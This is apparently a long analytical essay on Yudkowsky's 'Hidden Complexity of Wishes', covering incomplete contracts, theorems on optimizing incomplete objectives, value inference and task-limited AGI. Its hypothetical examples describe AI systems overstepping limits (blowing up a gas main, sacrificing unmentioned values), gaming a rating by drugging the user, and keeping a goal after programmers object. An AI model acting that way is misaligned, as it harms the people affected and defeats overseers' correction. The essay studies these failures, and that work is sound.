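Even contracts, which are requests written down carefully and often with lawyers' help, have gaps. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of a buyer who agrees to pay $200 for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday. The parties do not mean that the farmer must deliver even if a hurricane wipes out the crop, or that the buyer must pay for rotten peas, but the contract does not state these exceptions.

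Economists and legal scholars have several explanations for such gaps in contracts. The parties may be unable to imagine every contingency, or may find it too expensive to think them through and write them down. Courts cannot verify some conditions. Parties also leave gaps deliberately, because they expect to know more later and would rather renegotiate then or let a judge decide. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think most of these reasons also apply to the reward functions that define what an AI system aims for. They conclude that errors in reward functions are routine and largely unavoidable.

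A contract may omit conditions because the parties couldn't imagine them all, because drafting them would cost too much, or because the parties chose to leave them out. Only the first reason suggests that the missing conditions are countless. Drafting costs would leave gaps even if the list were finite, and a deliberate gap may be a single term that both sides have already discussed.

Contracts can work even when they leave terms unstated. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain this with the example of a robot that learns to carry boxes across an empty room. When somebody later puts a vase of water in its path, the robot knocks it over because its reward depends only on boxes. A person doing the job under a contract that pays for boxes and doesn't mention vases would walk around the vase. Breaking it could mean paying for it, losing the job or a good reputation, or feeling ashamed. Courts and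 custom in effect add a term to the contract, and both parties know in advance that they will.

The added term depends on the circumstances. If the boxes hold medical equipment that trauma patients need at once, the mover should take the direct path, even if that breaks the vase. If the vase is sacred, and the patients believe that breaking it will anger the gods and hinder their recovery, there is no easy answer. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore advise against building a particular community's norms into a machine, which they consider as impossible as writing a complete contract. They want machines that can predict what a community would condemn in the case at hand, and that treat that condemnation as a reason not to act. Prediction alone isn't enough, because someone can expect to be condemned and act anyway, as a burglar does.

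Their proposal is a conjecture about a research programme, and they did not build such a system. It also relies on a community having opinions on the matter. Courts have dealt with many broken vases, but custom offers little guidance on whether to sacrifice a fugue to save a mother.

Lawyers can also deal with gaps by keeping the agent under the principal's control. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) applies the law of agency, which governs relations such as those between a client and a lawyer, to AI systems. It quotes the legal scholar Roberto Tallarita, who compares AI programmers to a company's investors because both can write some rules but not one for every situation. Control has a drawback too, because a principal who supervises every step gets little benefit from delegating.

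### What happens to the things left out

Economists have also studied how people treat the parts of a job that a contract doesn't reward. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield recount a 1991 result by Holmström and Milgrom, who use teaching as an example. If a school pays a teacher by test scores, the teacher spends more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. The school may do better to pay a fixed salary, even though test scores are easy to measure and it does care about them.

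Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a stronger result about a machine that optimizes an incomplete objective. In their model, a human cares about L attributes of the world, and more of any attribute is better. A constraint, such as limited time or money, restricts how much of all the attributes there can be at once. The human can change the world only through a robot, and can give it an objective that includes only J of the attributes, where J is less than L. The robot increases this objective as far as possible, in steps the human can't predict.

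Their first theorem is that if the robot's changes settle to a final state, every unmentioned attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. The proof is that if an unmentioned attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the room this frees under the constraint to raise an attribute that the objective does mention. The objective would go up, so the state was not final.

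Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Its designer values ad revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's well-being, and adds the four together. The squares of the four can sum to at most 100. The objective includes only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. With invented starting values of 1 for each of these and 7 for each of the others, the system's progress looks like this:

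| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Objective given to the system | Total value to the designer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Pursuing the incomplete objective helps at first, because the site had too little revenue and engagement, but it does harm after the second row. The last step is the worst trade-off, since the objective rises by 1% and the system uses up all the remaining diversity and well-being.

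The damage stops at zero because negative numbers also have positive squares, so pushing diversity or well-being below zero would leave less room for revenue and engagement. The second theorem covers attributes that can fall much further and keep freeing room as they fall. It gives two conditions under which optimizing any incomplete objective must eventually push the human's utility below any given level. First, for every level of utility, the set of feasible states that reach that level must be closed and bounded, which roughly means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Second, at least one attribute missing from the objective must have a low enough minimum.

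An example with two attributes, x and y, shows how much harm leaving one out of an instruction can do. Suppose x + y can be at most 0, the human's utility is −e^(−x) − e^(−y), and the human tells the robot to maximize x. From x = y = 0, where utility is −2, the robot raises x and lowers y by the same amount. Utility falls to about −3.1 at x = 1, −148 at x = 5, and −22,000 at x = 10, because each further unit of x adds less utility than the last while each further unit of y lost removes more.

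If utility is x + y, the theorem no longer applies. The robot can drive x up and y down forever while the total stays at zero, because a unit of one always makes up for a unit of the other. People don't usually value things that way, and nobody would trade their mother's health for unlimited distance.

The theorem supports part of Yudkowsky's argument. It holds even if the objective mentions every attribute except one, which is close to his claim that no wish is safe unless it contains everything the wisher values. It also doesn't require the robot to be malicious or to make a mistake.

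However, it applies better to the distance wish than to wishes in general. The robot's objective must always go up when a mentioned attribute does. This is true of distance but not of the plain wish that "she is outside the building", because once the mother is on the pavement, sacrificing her health does nothing more to fulfil it. The robot must also keep optimizing to the end, whereas the Outcome Pump reweights what was likely anyway. Finally, the attributes must compete. A crew can carry her 20 metres without harming her, but no one can throw her 100 metres in a second or two and leave her well. The dog was safe under the plain wish for the same reasons, but the driver of the fire engine would not brake for it under an objective that always rewarded a little more speed.

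### Holding things still, and checking often

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies, one of which is for the robot to hold every unmentioned attribute at its present level. Any gain in the objective is then a real gain, provided the objective values the mentioned attributes as the human would with everything else unchanged. But the robot would have to protect many things that nobody has told it about, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this to remain hard to do reliably.

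Alternatively, the human can check on the robot at regular intervals and change its objective or switch it off. These checks guarantee nothing by themselves, because a perverse enough robot could destroy something valuable between two checks for a tiny gain. In the worst case, the human's best option is to switch it off immediately. So Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also assume that the robot is efficient, meaning that it destroys something only if this frees resources for its objective.

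They then define an attribute's *sensitivity* as the utility the human gains from a little more of it, divided by how much of the constraint that uses up. If the objective names the most sensitive attributes, an efficient robot will make the human better off for a while. In the recommender example, the designer chose well by naming revenue and engagement, which begin with a sensitivity of 0.5, compared with about 0.07 for the other two attributes. When all four reach 5, their sensitivities are equal, and a designer who checks then and switches the system off gets a total of 20, the maximum. The human can always reach the best possible state by combining both remedies. At each check, the human names the most and least sensitive attributes, and the robot holds the rest still.

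All this depends on the robot moving slowly compared with the human's reactions, and on the off switch working. The proof supports Wiener's advice about feedback, but it doesn't help anyone using an Outcome Pump.

### Reading wishes off the furniture

The human in that model has to know which attributes matter most. A robot might learn some of this by looking around. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) observed that people have usually been arranging a place for some time before a robot arrives. Suppose Alice tells a household robot to go to the purple door but forgets to mention the vase in the middle of the room. Most careless ways of crossing the room would have broken the vase by now, and it is still intact, so Alice probably cares about it.

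To make this inference, their algorithm takes different sets of preferences that Alice might have and calculates how likely she would have been, under each set, to leave the room in its present state. It does this by adding up the probabilities of all the courses of action that could have led to that state, assuming that she usually, but not always, chooses what suits her best. It then picks the preferences that make the present state most likely and adds them to the stated goal.

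Shah and colleagues compared this with three robots in small simulated worlds. One followed only the stated goal, one received a penalty for any change to the room, and one received a penalty for making other states harder to reach. The stated goal left something out in every world except an easy version of the battery task.

| Task | Stated goal only | Penalty for change | Penalty for lost options | Inference from the room |
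|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a vase | fails | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| Avoid a moving toy train | fails | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
| Pick apples without instructions | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
| Keep the train supplied with batteries, unasked | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
| Avoid a vase that Alice never went near | fails | succeeds | succeeds | fails |

The robot patched with a penalty for change broke the toy train at once, since a broken train stays where it is. Neither penalty could get a robot to pick apples or replace batteries, because both treat the changes people want like any other side effect. The robot that inferred what people wanted saw two apples in a basket and concluded that Alice was harvesting apples.

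The robot could not learn from the distant vase whether Alice cared about it. The vase was nowhere near her route, so she would have left it intact either way. This failure depends on the robot knowing where Alice started. If she might have started anywhere, some of her possible routes pass the vase, and the intact vase is then evidence that she cares about it.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) extends the idea by treating the state of a room as one of many kinds of choice from which a robot can learn, alongside demonstrations and corrections. In its example, a carpet that nobody has stepped on is a sign that people have been walking round it. The 2019 algorithm needed the rules of its small worlds and a list of the features that might matter. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021), Lindner, Shah and colleagues replaced these with learned models and reproduced a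 specific skill in a physics simulator from a single state.

The street outside the burning building provides this sort of evidence. The other houses are standing and their gas mains are intact, so a machine could infer that people don't want houses to explode. The fire is harder to interpret, because the method assumes that the present state is roughly what people were aiming for. A machine needs information about how fires start and spread to infer that the residents didn't cause this one on purpose.

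What people preserve and care for is only weak evidence of how they would trade one thing they value for another. The surviving copies of the Little Fugue are evidence that people value it, and the care people take of their mothers is evidence that they value them. But nobody has ever had to give up one for the other, so this evidence doesn't show how people would weigh the two.

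## How much information a safe wish must contain

A user who wants the device to weigh their mother against the Little Fugue has to tell it how much each is worth. Yudkowsky thinks a safe wish must also specify the value of everything else the user cares about, including things that seem unrelated to the fire. He writes, "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality," where "smaller" means containing less information.

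He doesn't set out the argument in steps, but it goes roughly like this:

1. A powerful granter can reach a goal by far more routes than the wisher can picture.
2. The routes affect different things along the way, so the wisher can't tell beforehand which of their values they will need to judge the route taken.
3. If the wisher rules out bad routes one at a time, the wish grows into a table of their verdicts on every possible route.
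4. The only compact substitute for the table is the rule that produces the verdicts, which is the wisher's whole morality.
5. That rule is finite, but it is large.
6. So a safe wish must contain the whole rule, and no short wish is safe.

The first step is right about the number of routes, but the Outcome Pump's behavior depends on their probabilities. If the wish is only that the mother be outside, a billion strange ways out make no practical difference when their combined chance is one in a trillion. The step matters more for a planner, which can find an improbable route and take it on purpose.

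The second step is also true, but it proves less than it seems to. Travellers can't predict which of their belongings they will miss, and they still don't pack everything they own. The important questions are how often a value left out of the wish turns out to be needed, and how bad the result is when that happens. Yudkowsky partly concedes this when he says that the problem is worse for wishes that cover a longer time or a wider range than a rescue from a fire. This suggests that some wishes must contain more than others.

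### One sum at a time

For the third step, Yudkowsky reuses his parable of Artificial Addition, in which programmers try to build an expert in arithmetic by typing in facts. They tell it that fifteen plus fifteen is thirty, that fifteen plus sixteen is thirty-one, and so on. Covering every pair of numbers below 1,000 takes a million entries, and allowing one more digit multiplies the table by a hundred. The rule schoolchildren use, adding each column and carrying, fits in a few lines and works for numbers of any length.

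Someone who patches a wish adds a single judgment to it but leaves out the method they used to reach that judgment. For example, they foresee that an explosion would kill their mother, so they forbid explosions. People work out that it is a bad idea to blow up a burning building with their mother inside when the case comes up, because nobody's brain contains a prerecorded statement to that effect.

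This explains well why patches feel endless, but it doesn't show that morality is complicated. A table of every possible sum would also be endless, yet the rule for addition is tiny. If the endless exceptions to a wish were the only evidence, the rule behind them could be just as short.

The fourth step offers a choice between the table and the complete rule, but there are partial rules in between. For example, the sum of two whole numbers is odd if and only if exactly one of them is odd. A checker that tests only this will still catch about half of all random wrong answers. That helps with a careless clerk, but not with somebody who wants the largest answer that will pass, since they can write a hundred nines whenever the sum should be odd. A condition such as "alive next month" is also a partial rule, and how much it protects the wisher depends on how hard the granter searches for extreme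 outcomes that satisfy it.

Yudkowsky also compares wishing to chess, where nobody could program a player by listing a move for every position. But a chess program can work from a definition of checkmate a few lines long, without a description of what is wrong with each bad move. A short goal is enough because the players want nothing else from the game, so losing a knight along the way doesn't matter to the winner. The user outside the burning building does care about what is lost in the rescue. The case for a long wish therefore has to rest on how many things people care about, not on the number of paths, so the argument depends mostly on the fifth step.

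### The shortest program

Yudkowsky measures the size of the rule by its *Kolmogorov complexity*. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program, in a fixed language, that produces it. A million zeros have a very low complexity, because a one-line program can print them. So do the first million digits of pi, which look random but come from a short formula. A record of a million coin flips almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because there are far fewer short programs than possible records. Fewer than one in a thousand of these records can be produced by a program more than ten bits shorter than the record itself.

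The amount of information a safe wish must contain differs from the number of bits of selection the Outcome Pump applies, which is why a wish for a thousand heads in a row could be short.

For a morality, the program would take any two outcomes and always return the one the wisher would prefer. Yudkowsky argues that the shortest such program is finite because the brain isn't infinitely complicated. A full simulation of the wisher's brain would give all of the wisher's verdicts, so its length is an upper limit. That limit is enormous, since a brain has about a hundred trillion connections, but many of them are used for things like balance or remembering phone numbers, which have no bearing on what the wisher values. One commenter under the essay concluded that the only safe genie is yourself, because nobody can know your total mind without being it.

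Yudkowsky points out that the information a safe wish must contain could be finite without being small, but that doesn't show that it is large. He argues that it is large because people value many things, which don't reduce to happiness or reproductive fitness, though in this essay he mostly asserts this. The questions about murderers and fugues do support him, because their answers seem to depend on one another in ways that no obvious formula captures. Somebody who believes that morality comes down to a single principle will answer that the digits of pi don't look as if they came from a formula either, yet a short one generates them. That person still has to define happiness, or whatever the principle mentions, in terms that a machine can use, and the definition might be long.

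No general method can calculate how much information a safe wish must contain, because no program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every object. If one could, a short program could use it to find and print the first object with a complexity above a billion bits. That short program would then be a description of the object far less than a billion bits long, which is a contradiction. Writing a program that works establishes an upper limit, but failing to find a shorter one does little to show that none exists.

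### Short in English

The answer also depends on the language. If someone translates a program from language B into language A, the worst they need to do is put an interpreter for B, written in A, in front of it. This gives

complexity in A ≤ complexity in B + length of the interpreter

The interpreter's length doesn't depend on the object, so the choice of language hardly matters for very large objects, but it can matter more than anything else for a single object of moderate size. For example, a designer could invent a language in which one symbol means "whatever this wisher would judge best". A complete morality would then take one bit to describe, and the interpreter would contain the rest of the information.

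Two commenters ran into this difficulty without naming it. The first said they would build the genie to respond only in ways that cannot physically or mentally injure any of the participants. The second invited them to write back when they could encode that phrase in an existing programming language. The condition is short in English because English speakers already know what an injury is. Another commenter proposed wishing for an unsafe genie to behave like a safe one, which raises the same difficulty. Someone replied that a person who can rigorously define safety has already solved the problem.

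Choosing a language also means assuming that some things are more likely than others. If someone produces programs by flipping coins, a particular program of n bits turns up with probability 2^−n, so a shorter program is more likely than a longer one. Statisticians call a starting assumption like this a *prior*. The same object can be much more or less likely under a different prior. Someone typing at random on a keyboard with 27 keys, one for each letter and one for the space, has about a 1 in 2^86 chance of typing "to be or not to be". If one person in eight gives that phrase when asked for a line of Shakespeare, picking it out from their answers takes only three bits.

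A later commenter used this to attack the essay, arguing that complexity only makes sense relative to a prior, and that the prior here is an English-speaking evil genie, which nobody would seriously use to predict how an advanced AI will behave. The description is unfair to the Outcome Pump, which isn't evil and doesn't speak English, but the general objection is sound. A morality that needs a very long program in an ordinary programming language might be quite likely to result from some other process, such as one that starts from human writing. Whether this makes it easy to get a machine to pursue human values is a separate dispute.

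### Between a hundred bits and a billion

In 2024, Yudkowsky roughly estimated that a safe wish needs more than a hundred bits of information but fewer than a billion. He used 13,333 bits as a placeholder.

A hundred bits is about twelve characters of ordinary computer text, and a billion bits is 125 megabytes. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, estimated that English carries roughly one bit per letter, because readers can often guess the next letter. At that rate, 13,333 bits is a little over 2,000 words, roughly the length of *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*.

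These figures aren't based on measurement. The lower limit assumes only that a dozen characters can't hold everything a person cares about, which few people would dispute unless the language had been designed to make that description short. The upper limit presumably assumes that values are much simpler than brains. For scale, the human genome holds about six billion bits before compression, most of which have nothing to do with judgement. The genome doesn't set a ceiling, because people also learn values after they are born. Yudkowsky doesn't name a language, and he seems to have chosen 13,333 so that nobody would mistake it for an estimate.

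An exchange in the comments suggests that the exact figure matters less than one might expect. One participant set out an argument about AI that depends on human values being complex. A machine gets its values from some process. If its makers can't steer that process towards anything specific, it is less likely to produce complex values than simple ones, so the machine probably won't share ours.

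Another participant replied that the conclusion hardly depends on the complexity. The chance of hitting a particular 100-bit target by luck is about 1 in 10^30, and for 13,333 bits it is about 1 in 10^4,014. Both are too small to rely on. If the makers can instead install any values they like, even a billion bits is no obstacle, because a phone stores far more than that.

The same participant noticed that complexity does matter when people have some control over a machine's goals, but not much. Suppose the makers can reliably fix 1,000 bits of its goal and the rest is filled in at random. They could then give it a goal of 100 bits but not one of 13,333.

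### Three claims that don't stand or fall together

The essay contains three claims that are easy to run together.

Short physical descriptions fail to capture what a person wants. Yudkowsky has since restated the essay's point in similar terms, saying that crisp physical predicates won't express it. The wish to increase the mother's distance from the building is a convincing example. But physical descriptions also fail for things that have nothing to do with morality. It would be very hard to define a chair, or a photograph of a cat, by the positions of its atoms. Part of the user's trouble is that "alive" and "my mother" are hard to express in terms of what a scanner detects, and they would be just as hard to express if the user valued nothing except keeping her alive.

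The second claim is that values are complex. This could be true even if some short wishes worked very well, and the failure of short wishes doesn't establish it.

The third claim, that a safe granter must share all of the wisher's values, has the least support, though it needs the most. A reader of the essay offered a counterexample: a superintelligence that carries out the intent of any command given with the right authorisation code and is very good at working out what people intend. It would be terrible in the hands of a tyrant, but it would be safe for whoever gave the command, and it wouldn't have anyone's values. Yudkowsky could fairly reply that something must make the machine act on the speaker's intent, and that this intent includes everything the speaker would insist on. But then the machine can consult the speaker's values, so the wish doesn't need to contain them.

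Even a genie that fully shared the wisher's goals would not need to share the wisher's beliefs. One commenter wished for a genie with the commenter's own goals and prior probabilities. Another asked whether the first wouldn't prefer a genie whose probabilities matched reality. A third said it would be silly to ask for a genie with the wisher's beliefs, since the wisher and an unsafe genie together already form such a system.

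### How safe is safe?

How much a safe wish must contain depends on what "safe" means, which Yudkowsky never defines. If a safe wish must produce the best result the wisher could have had, it probably needs to contain all of their values. If it only has to leave them better off than not wishing, it can omit anything they would give up to get what they wished for. For example, a user who would lose the dog to save their mother doesn't need to mention the dog.

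On this view, a wish needs to mention only the values that outrank it. That makes the list much shorter, but it ignores the way losses add up. Suppose the mother's life is worth 100 on some scale and thirty other things are worth 5 each. None of the thirty outranks her, so the wish mentions none of them, and a granter could destroy them all, for a total loss of 150. The wish therefore needs a limit on total damage as well as a list of the things that matter more than she does.

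To illustrate how much less information a lower standard requires, suppose the wisher cares about 1,000 things, each with a fixed value between one and a million, and the granter's language already has a name for each one.

| What the wish records | Bits needed |
|---|---|
| The exact value of each thing | 20,000 |
| The value of each thing to within a factor of two | 5,000 |
| Whether losing each thing would be a disaster | 1,000 |
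| The same, when only 30 losses would be disasters | about 190 |

The last figure is low because there are only about 2^190 ways to choose 30 things out of 1,000. Listing disasters instead of exact values makes this wish about a hundred times shorter. But if the wish also has to explain what a name like "alive" means, that explanation could be longer than everything in the table. Yudkowsky would also object to the fixed values, since he thinks the value of each thing depends on what happens to the others.

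*Chaining the evil genie*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses an even lower standard, counting a goal as safe if pursuing it doesn't cause an existential catastrophe. The essay describes a familiar conversation in which one person proposes goals for a super-intelligent AI and another finds ways for the AI to satisfy the letter of each one while killing everyone, until the first person gives up. It accepts this as a great argument that some AI systems could be an existential threat and that most would be misaligned, but not as proof that safe goals are impossible, or even difficult to find.

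That reasoning is correct. Twenty failures are evidence about the kind of goal people think of in conversation. Even if one such goal in ten were safe, twenty in a row would fail about 12% of the time. But even if a safe wish exists, the user in the burning-building example has to recognise it, and they can't tell a wish with no loopholes from one whose loopholes nobody has found.

An early commenter on Yudkowsky's essay proposed aiming for genies that are nearly safe. The commenter argued that these must far outnumber perfectly safe ones, so the search for a totally safe genie is unrealistic. The commenter's examples were a genie that adopts the moral code of a random living person before it acts, and a safe genie with some noise added.

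The first example is quite persuasive about safety, at least in this fire, since hardly anyone would get the mother out by blowing her up. But it barely shortens the wish. Picking one person out of eight billion takes 33 bits, so a genie that may choose anybody saves the wisher only 33 bits, and each of the eight billion moral codes is still a whole human morality. The noisy genie has the same drawback, because a safe genie with noise added still contains everything the safe genie did. Both examples show that a granter can tolerate errors, but neither describes a granter that contains little information.

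Other people on LessWrong saw less value in degrees of safety. One thought that a genie that honours the connotations of a request might be ten times safer than a literal one, but considered the difference negligible and would use such a genie only if absolutely desperate. The user of the Outcome Pump is that desperate, and would benefit from a tenfold reduction in the chance of killing their mother.

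### Painting all the cars pink

Nine years after the essay, Yudkowsky wrote about a kind of genie that his original three classes had left out. *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (Yudkowsky, 2016) collects research problems in building a safe artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with abilities as broad as a person's. The goal is an AGI that can paint all cars pink without turning everything it could ever reach into pink-painted cars. The page appeared on Arbital, a reference site for which he wrote much of the material on AI.

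Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* defines a task-directed AGI as a system that follows a series of human orders, each of limited scope. An order has limited scope if a bounded amount of effort and resources can complete it and more effort wouldn't fulfil it any further. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this type of system a Genie, as opposed to a Sovereign, which pursues long-term goals on its own initiative. According to Arbital, a safe Genie might be easier to build, partly because it can question the user before and during the task, though it must notice an ambiguity before it can ask about it.

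By this definition, "get her outside" is a task, but "get her as far away as possible" is not. The same distinction separated the plain wish from the distance wish, which suggests that Yudkowsky's example is persuasive partly because its goal has no limit.

*Limited AGI*, a short entry by Yudkowsky, describes a second advantage. A system that only carries out tasks of limited scope may need only limited physical and mental powers. He states the safety principle for such a system as "don't run the search", in contrast to making sure that a search returns the right answer. In the fire example, such a machine would never consider gas mains, so nobody would have to tell it what is wrong with exploding them. Much of what makes human rescuers safe is that they don't consider such plans either.

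More power and more intelligence are useful for almost any goal, so Yudkowsky expects that designers would have to stop the system from seeking them in many places. Limits are also hard to draw, because a system can often derive a particular skill from more general ones. For example, a machine that knows chemistry and plumbing can work out how gas explosions happen without being taught.

The 2007 essay says that the only safe genie is one that shares all your judgement criteria, but the later pages treat a powerful granter that doesn't share all of its user's values as a reasonable thing to try to build. It is hard to hold both views without weakening the first to something like "the only completely safe genie". Even so, Yudkowsky says only that a task-based system might be safer than a Sovereign, so it could still be very dangerous, and he doesn't say that a short wish would be enough. The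 protection comes from questions to the user, limited resources and searches that the machine never runs, and somebody has to design all of these.

A limited task can also affect many values. If the task is to paint the world's cars pink, the owners care what colour their cars are, and some of them will be driving when the painting is due to start. One sceptic questioned whether small tasks are easier to specify, suggesting that putting a strawberry on a plate could be harder to specify than what people would want on reflection, because what an agent values may be a natural concept that a machine can learn.

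### A granter with all our standards

The commenter who brought up tasty food and "limited time offer" signs wondered whether a wish would be safe even if the user somehow got everything into it. This worry is the opposite of most of the objections.

The comment starts from overfitting, a standard problem in statistics. A formula that fits existing data well is likely to predict new data well only if it was chosen from a narrow range of formulas. Suppose someone has ten measurements and wants a formula that predicts the eleventh. If they can use only straight lines, a line that passes close to all ten points probably reflects a real trend. But a curve with ten adjustable numbers can be made to pass exactly through any ten points (provided no two are measured at the same place), so its perfect fit is no evidence about the eleventh.

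The commenter suspected that human judgement works in a similar way. People's standards may omit some good properties because highly rated outcomes usually have them anyway. The good results would then depend on both the standards and the narrow range of options, and uploading the standards into a genie would not transfer that narrow range.

In the fire example, the user wants their mother to be healthy, calm and close to her family. Any rescue by a fire crew would leave her the same person, since firefighters have no way to change who she is. A more powerful granter could return her healthier, calmer and fonder of her children than she has ever been. That outcome would better meet every criterion the user listed, but many people would feel they had lost their mother.

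One answer is that the user would object if asked, so "still herself" was already among their standards. That resolves this example and probably most others that anybody can describe. The worry remains for losses that the user would not notice or would not mind, but it is unclear in what sense those losses take away anything valuable. The commenter admitted that the question might be ill-formed, since "safe" may mean only predictably maximising one's own standards.

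Another commenter feared that human morality is inconsistent, or naive about parts of reality that people don't know about yet. Formalising it for a machine might then only make a mistake rigorous, as formalising Ptolemy's Earth-centred astronomy would. Someone in the thread replied, "You're right. Hence, CEV." CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. It is the same proposal that included the Last Judge.

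Extrapolation would correct mistakes that come from ignorance. It may do less for the worry that people's standards are reliable only in a narrow range of conditions, because it takes those standards still further from the conditions in which they formed. A limited task instead keeps the choice among options that people have some practice in judging. If the commenter is right, a machine that considers only doors, ladders and hoses could be safer than one that considers everything, even if the first knows only a few of the user's values and the second knows them all.

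## Does the example assume an optimizer that cannot understand intent?

The Outcome Pump has no model of its user, so it can't understand what they intend. People disagree about what this means for a system that can, such as an AI that reads English and predicts people well. A better-informed machine would save the mother if she died because the device lacked information about what its user wanted. But if she died because the device's goal was only to increase her distance from the building, a better-informed machine with the same goal would kill her too, probably sooner.

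### "It has to know"

Jiro, a commenter on LessWrong, objected to a stock example of an AI with a trivial goal, in which somebody tells a superintelligent AI to make paperclips and it kills people in the process. Jiro didn't find this realistic, because a superintelligence would have to know that the speaker meant "make paperclips without killing anyone". If it knows that, Jiro argued, the programmers can fix the problem by programming it to make paperclips in the way they mean.

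Nearly everyone in the dispute accepts that a superintelligence would know. They argue about whether the programmers could make use of what it knows.

Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher, developed the objection at length in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014). He attacked stories in which programmers tell an AI to make people happy and it puts everyone on a dopamine drip despite their protests. He had already argued that an AI too confused to tell human pleasure from a drip would be confused about everything else. It might not realise, for example, that a million amps would fry its circuits. He concluded that such a machine would never become powerful enough to hurt anyone.

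In the 2014 paper, Loosemore blames these stories on an assumption he calls the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. Under this doctrine, the AI treats whatever its reasoning produces as certain, even when it has good evidence that its reasoning can go wrong and everyone around it insists that it has. Loosemore prefers a design in which a goal consists of many weak constraints that the system weighs together. Such a system could not choose a plan that violated thousands of these constraints just because the plan satisfied a single definition of happiness.

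This works well against an AI that is trying to make people happy and is mistaken about happiness, but not against an AI that has made no mistake. *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a discussion on LessWrong, contains the usual reply. Yudkowsky expects the AI in the story to go ahead with the drip, but he doesn't expect it to be certain or to ignore the protests. It would listen, update its beliefs, and realise that its programmers now regard the goal as a mistake, but it would still act the same way because nobody had programmed it to want what its programmers want.

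Loosemore thought such replies merely repeated the incoherent claims his paper had refuted. Someone warned him that an AI able to rewrite its goals would also be dangerous, since nobody could tell what its goals would be after enough rewrites. He answered that he was interested in what an AI would do once it *knew* its goals were rigidly written, not in the rigidity itself.

Whether the machine changes course when its programmers object depends on how it treats its goal. A machine that treats their words as evidence of what they wanted will revise its goal, while one that treats the words as the goal itself will learn that they object but keep the same goal. Both designs are coherent, so Loosemore is wrong to call the second incoherent, but his opponents can't assume that a real AI would work that way.

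### The same knowledge and three different plans

A standard planner chooses the plan a with the highest expected score:

expected score of a = the sum over all outcomes o of P(o | a) × U(o)

P(o | a) is the planner's belief about how likely outcome o is under plan a, and U(o) is how strongly it prefers that outcome. What the user wants is a fact about the world, so a good planner will represent it in P, for example to predict when the user will try to switch it off. What the user wants affects U only if the planner's design or training made U depend on it.

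Suppose a planner outside the burning building has three options, and the user will type in a rating from 0 to 100 afterwards. (The numbers are invented.)

| Plan | Mother's distance | What the user would think of it beforehand | Rating the user types afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call a fire crew | 20 metres | 95 | 95 |
| Explode the gas main | 100 metres | 0 | 0 |
| Leave her inside and drug the user | 0 metres | 0 | 100 |

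A planner that pursues the mother's distance from the building explodes the gas main. One that pursues the judgement the user makes beforehand will call the crew, and one that pursues a high typed rating will drug the user. All three could know every number in the table, and better predictions would not change their choices. Showing that a machine understands people therefore doesn't show that it will do what they want.

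Rob Bensinger of MIRI summarized this point as "the genie knows, but doesn't care" in a September 2013 follow-up to Yudkowsky's essay. He begins with someone who wishes for their values to be fulfilled and ends up in a heap of ashes. The person reasons that this can't have happened, because a superintelligence would be smart enough to understand the wish and powerful enough to grant it, and nobody built it to hate them. They overlook the possibility that the genie understands the wish but isn't trying to grant it as they meant it.

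Bensinger then considers Jiro's proposed fix, which is to build a machine that follows the real meaning of instructions in general and then ask it to do what people want. Programmers could instead write human preferences into the machine directly, or program it to work out those preferences and satisfy them. Bensinger lists seven problems with treating Jiro's approach as a solution. Several concern language. For instance, meaning may turn out to be thousands of unrelated problems, or may be harder to pin down than ethics.

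A commenter replied that the language problems have to be solved anyway, since nobody would call a machine a general intelligence if it couldn't hold a conversation. Understanding English is therefore not an extra requirement of Jiro's route, and the language problems hardly seem to be an objection to it now that machines read English well.

Bensinger has two better points. The first is that the "do" in "do what you're told" leaves a machine a lot of room, even when it understands the command. The second is that programmers can't ask a superintelligence what to write before they build it. He assumes they first write a modest "seed" AI, which then improves itself into a superintelligence. The superintelligence could work out exactly what they should have written, but it may know that they would have chosen differently and still pursue the goal they gave it. "Do what I mean" is a good instruction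 for a machine that already pursues what people mean, but Bensinger says that programmers who found code to make an AI care about their true intentions would already have solved the problem.

He also gave reasons to expect the seed to become a good programmer before it becomes a good judge of ethics. Intelligence is useful for nearly every goal, while acting on human values is useful for hardly any. It is also easier to reward a machine for becoming smarter than for giving increasingly correct answers to moral dilemmas. These predictions about which ability develops first could be wrong even if the distinction between knowing and caring is sound.

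### What the 2024 note claims

In a May 2024 note, Yudkowsky applies this distinction to his own essay. He writes that people were misrepresenting it as proof that he and MIRI had expected superintelligences to have trouble understanding human values. He calls this obviously false and points out that the example doesn't involve an AI, though he would have used one if he had been writing about what AIs can't do. The essay was about how complex human values are, which matters within a larger argument because it affects how much has to get into what an AI *wants*.

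The historical record supports him on understanding. Bensinger's essay, which appeared a decade before anyone was arguing about GPT-4, states explicitly that the genie knows what is meant. In another old LessWrong thread about genies, a commenter asked who was supposed to be claiming that a genie that does what it's told is easier to build than one that does what is meant, and noted that Yudkowsky's essay makes no such claim, since the Outcome Pump doesn't take English. Later in the thread, a participant distinguished two easily confused stories, one in which a programmer makes a mistake when translating "cure cancer" into formal criteria, and another in which somebody says "cure cancer" to a superintelligent AI and it kills everyone. The burning building example is a story of the first kind.

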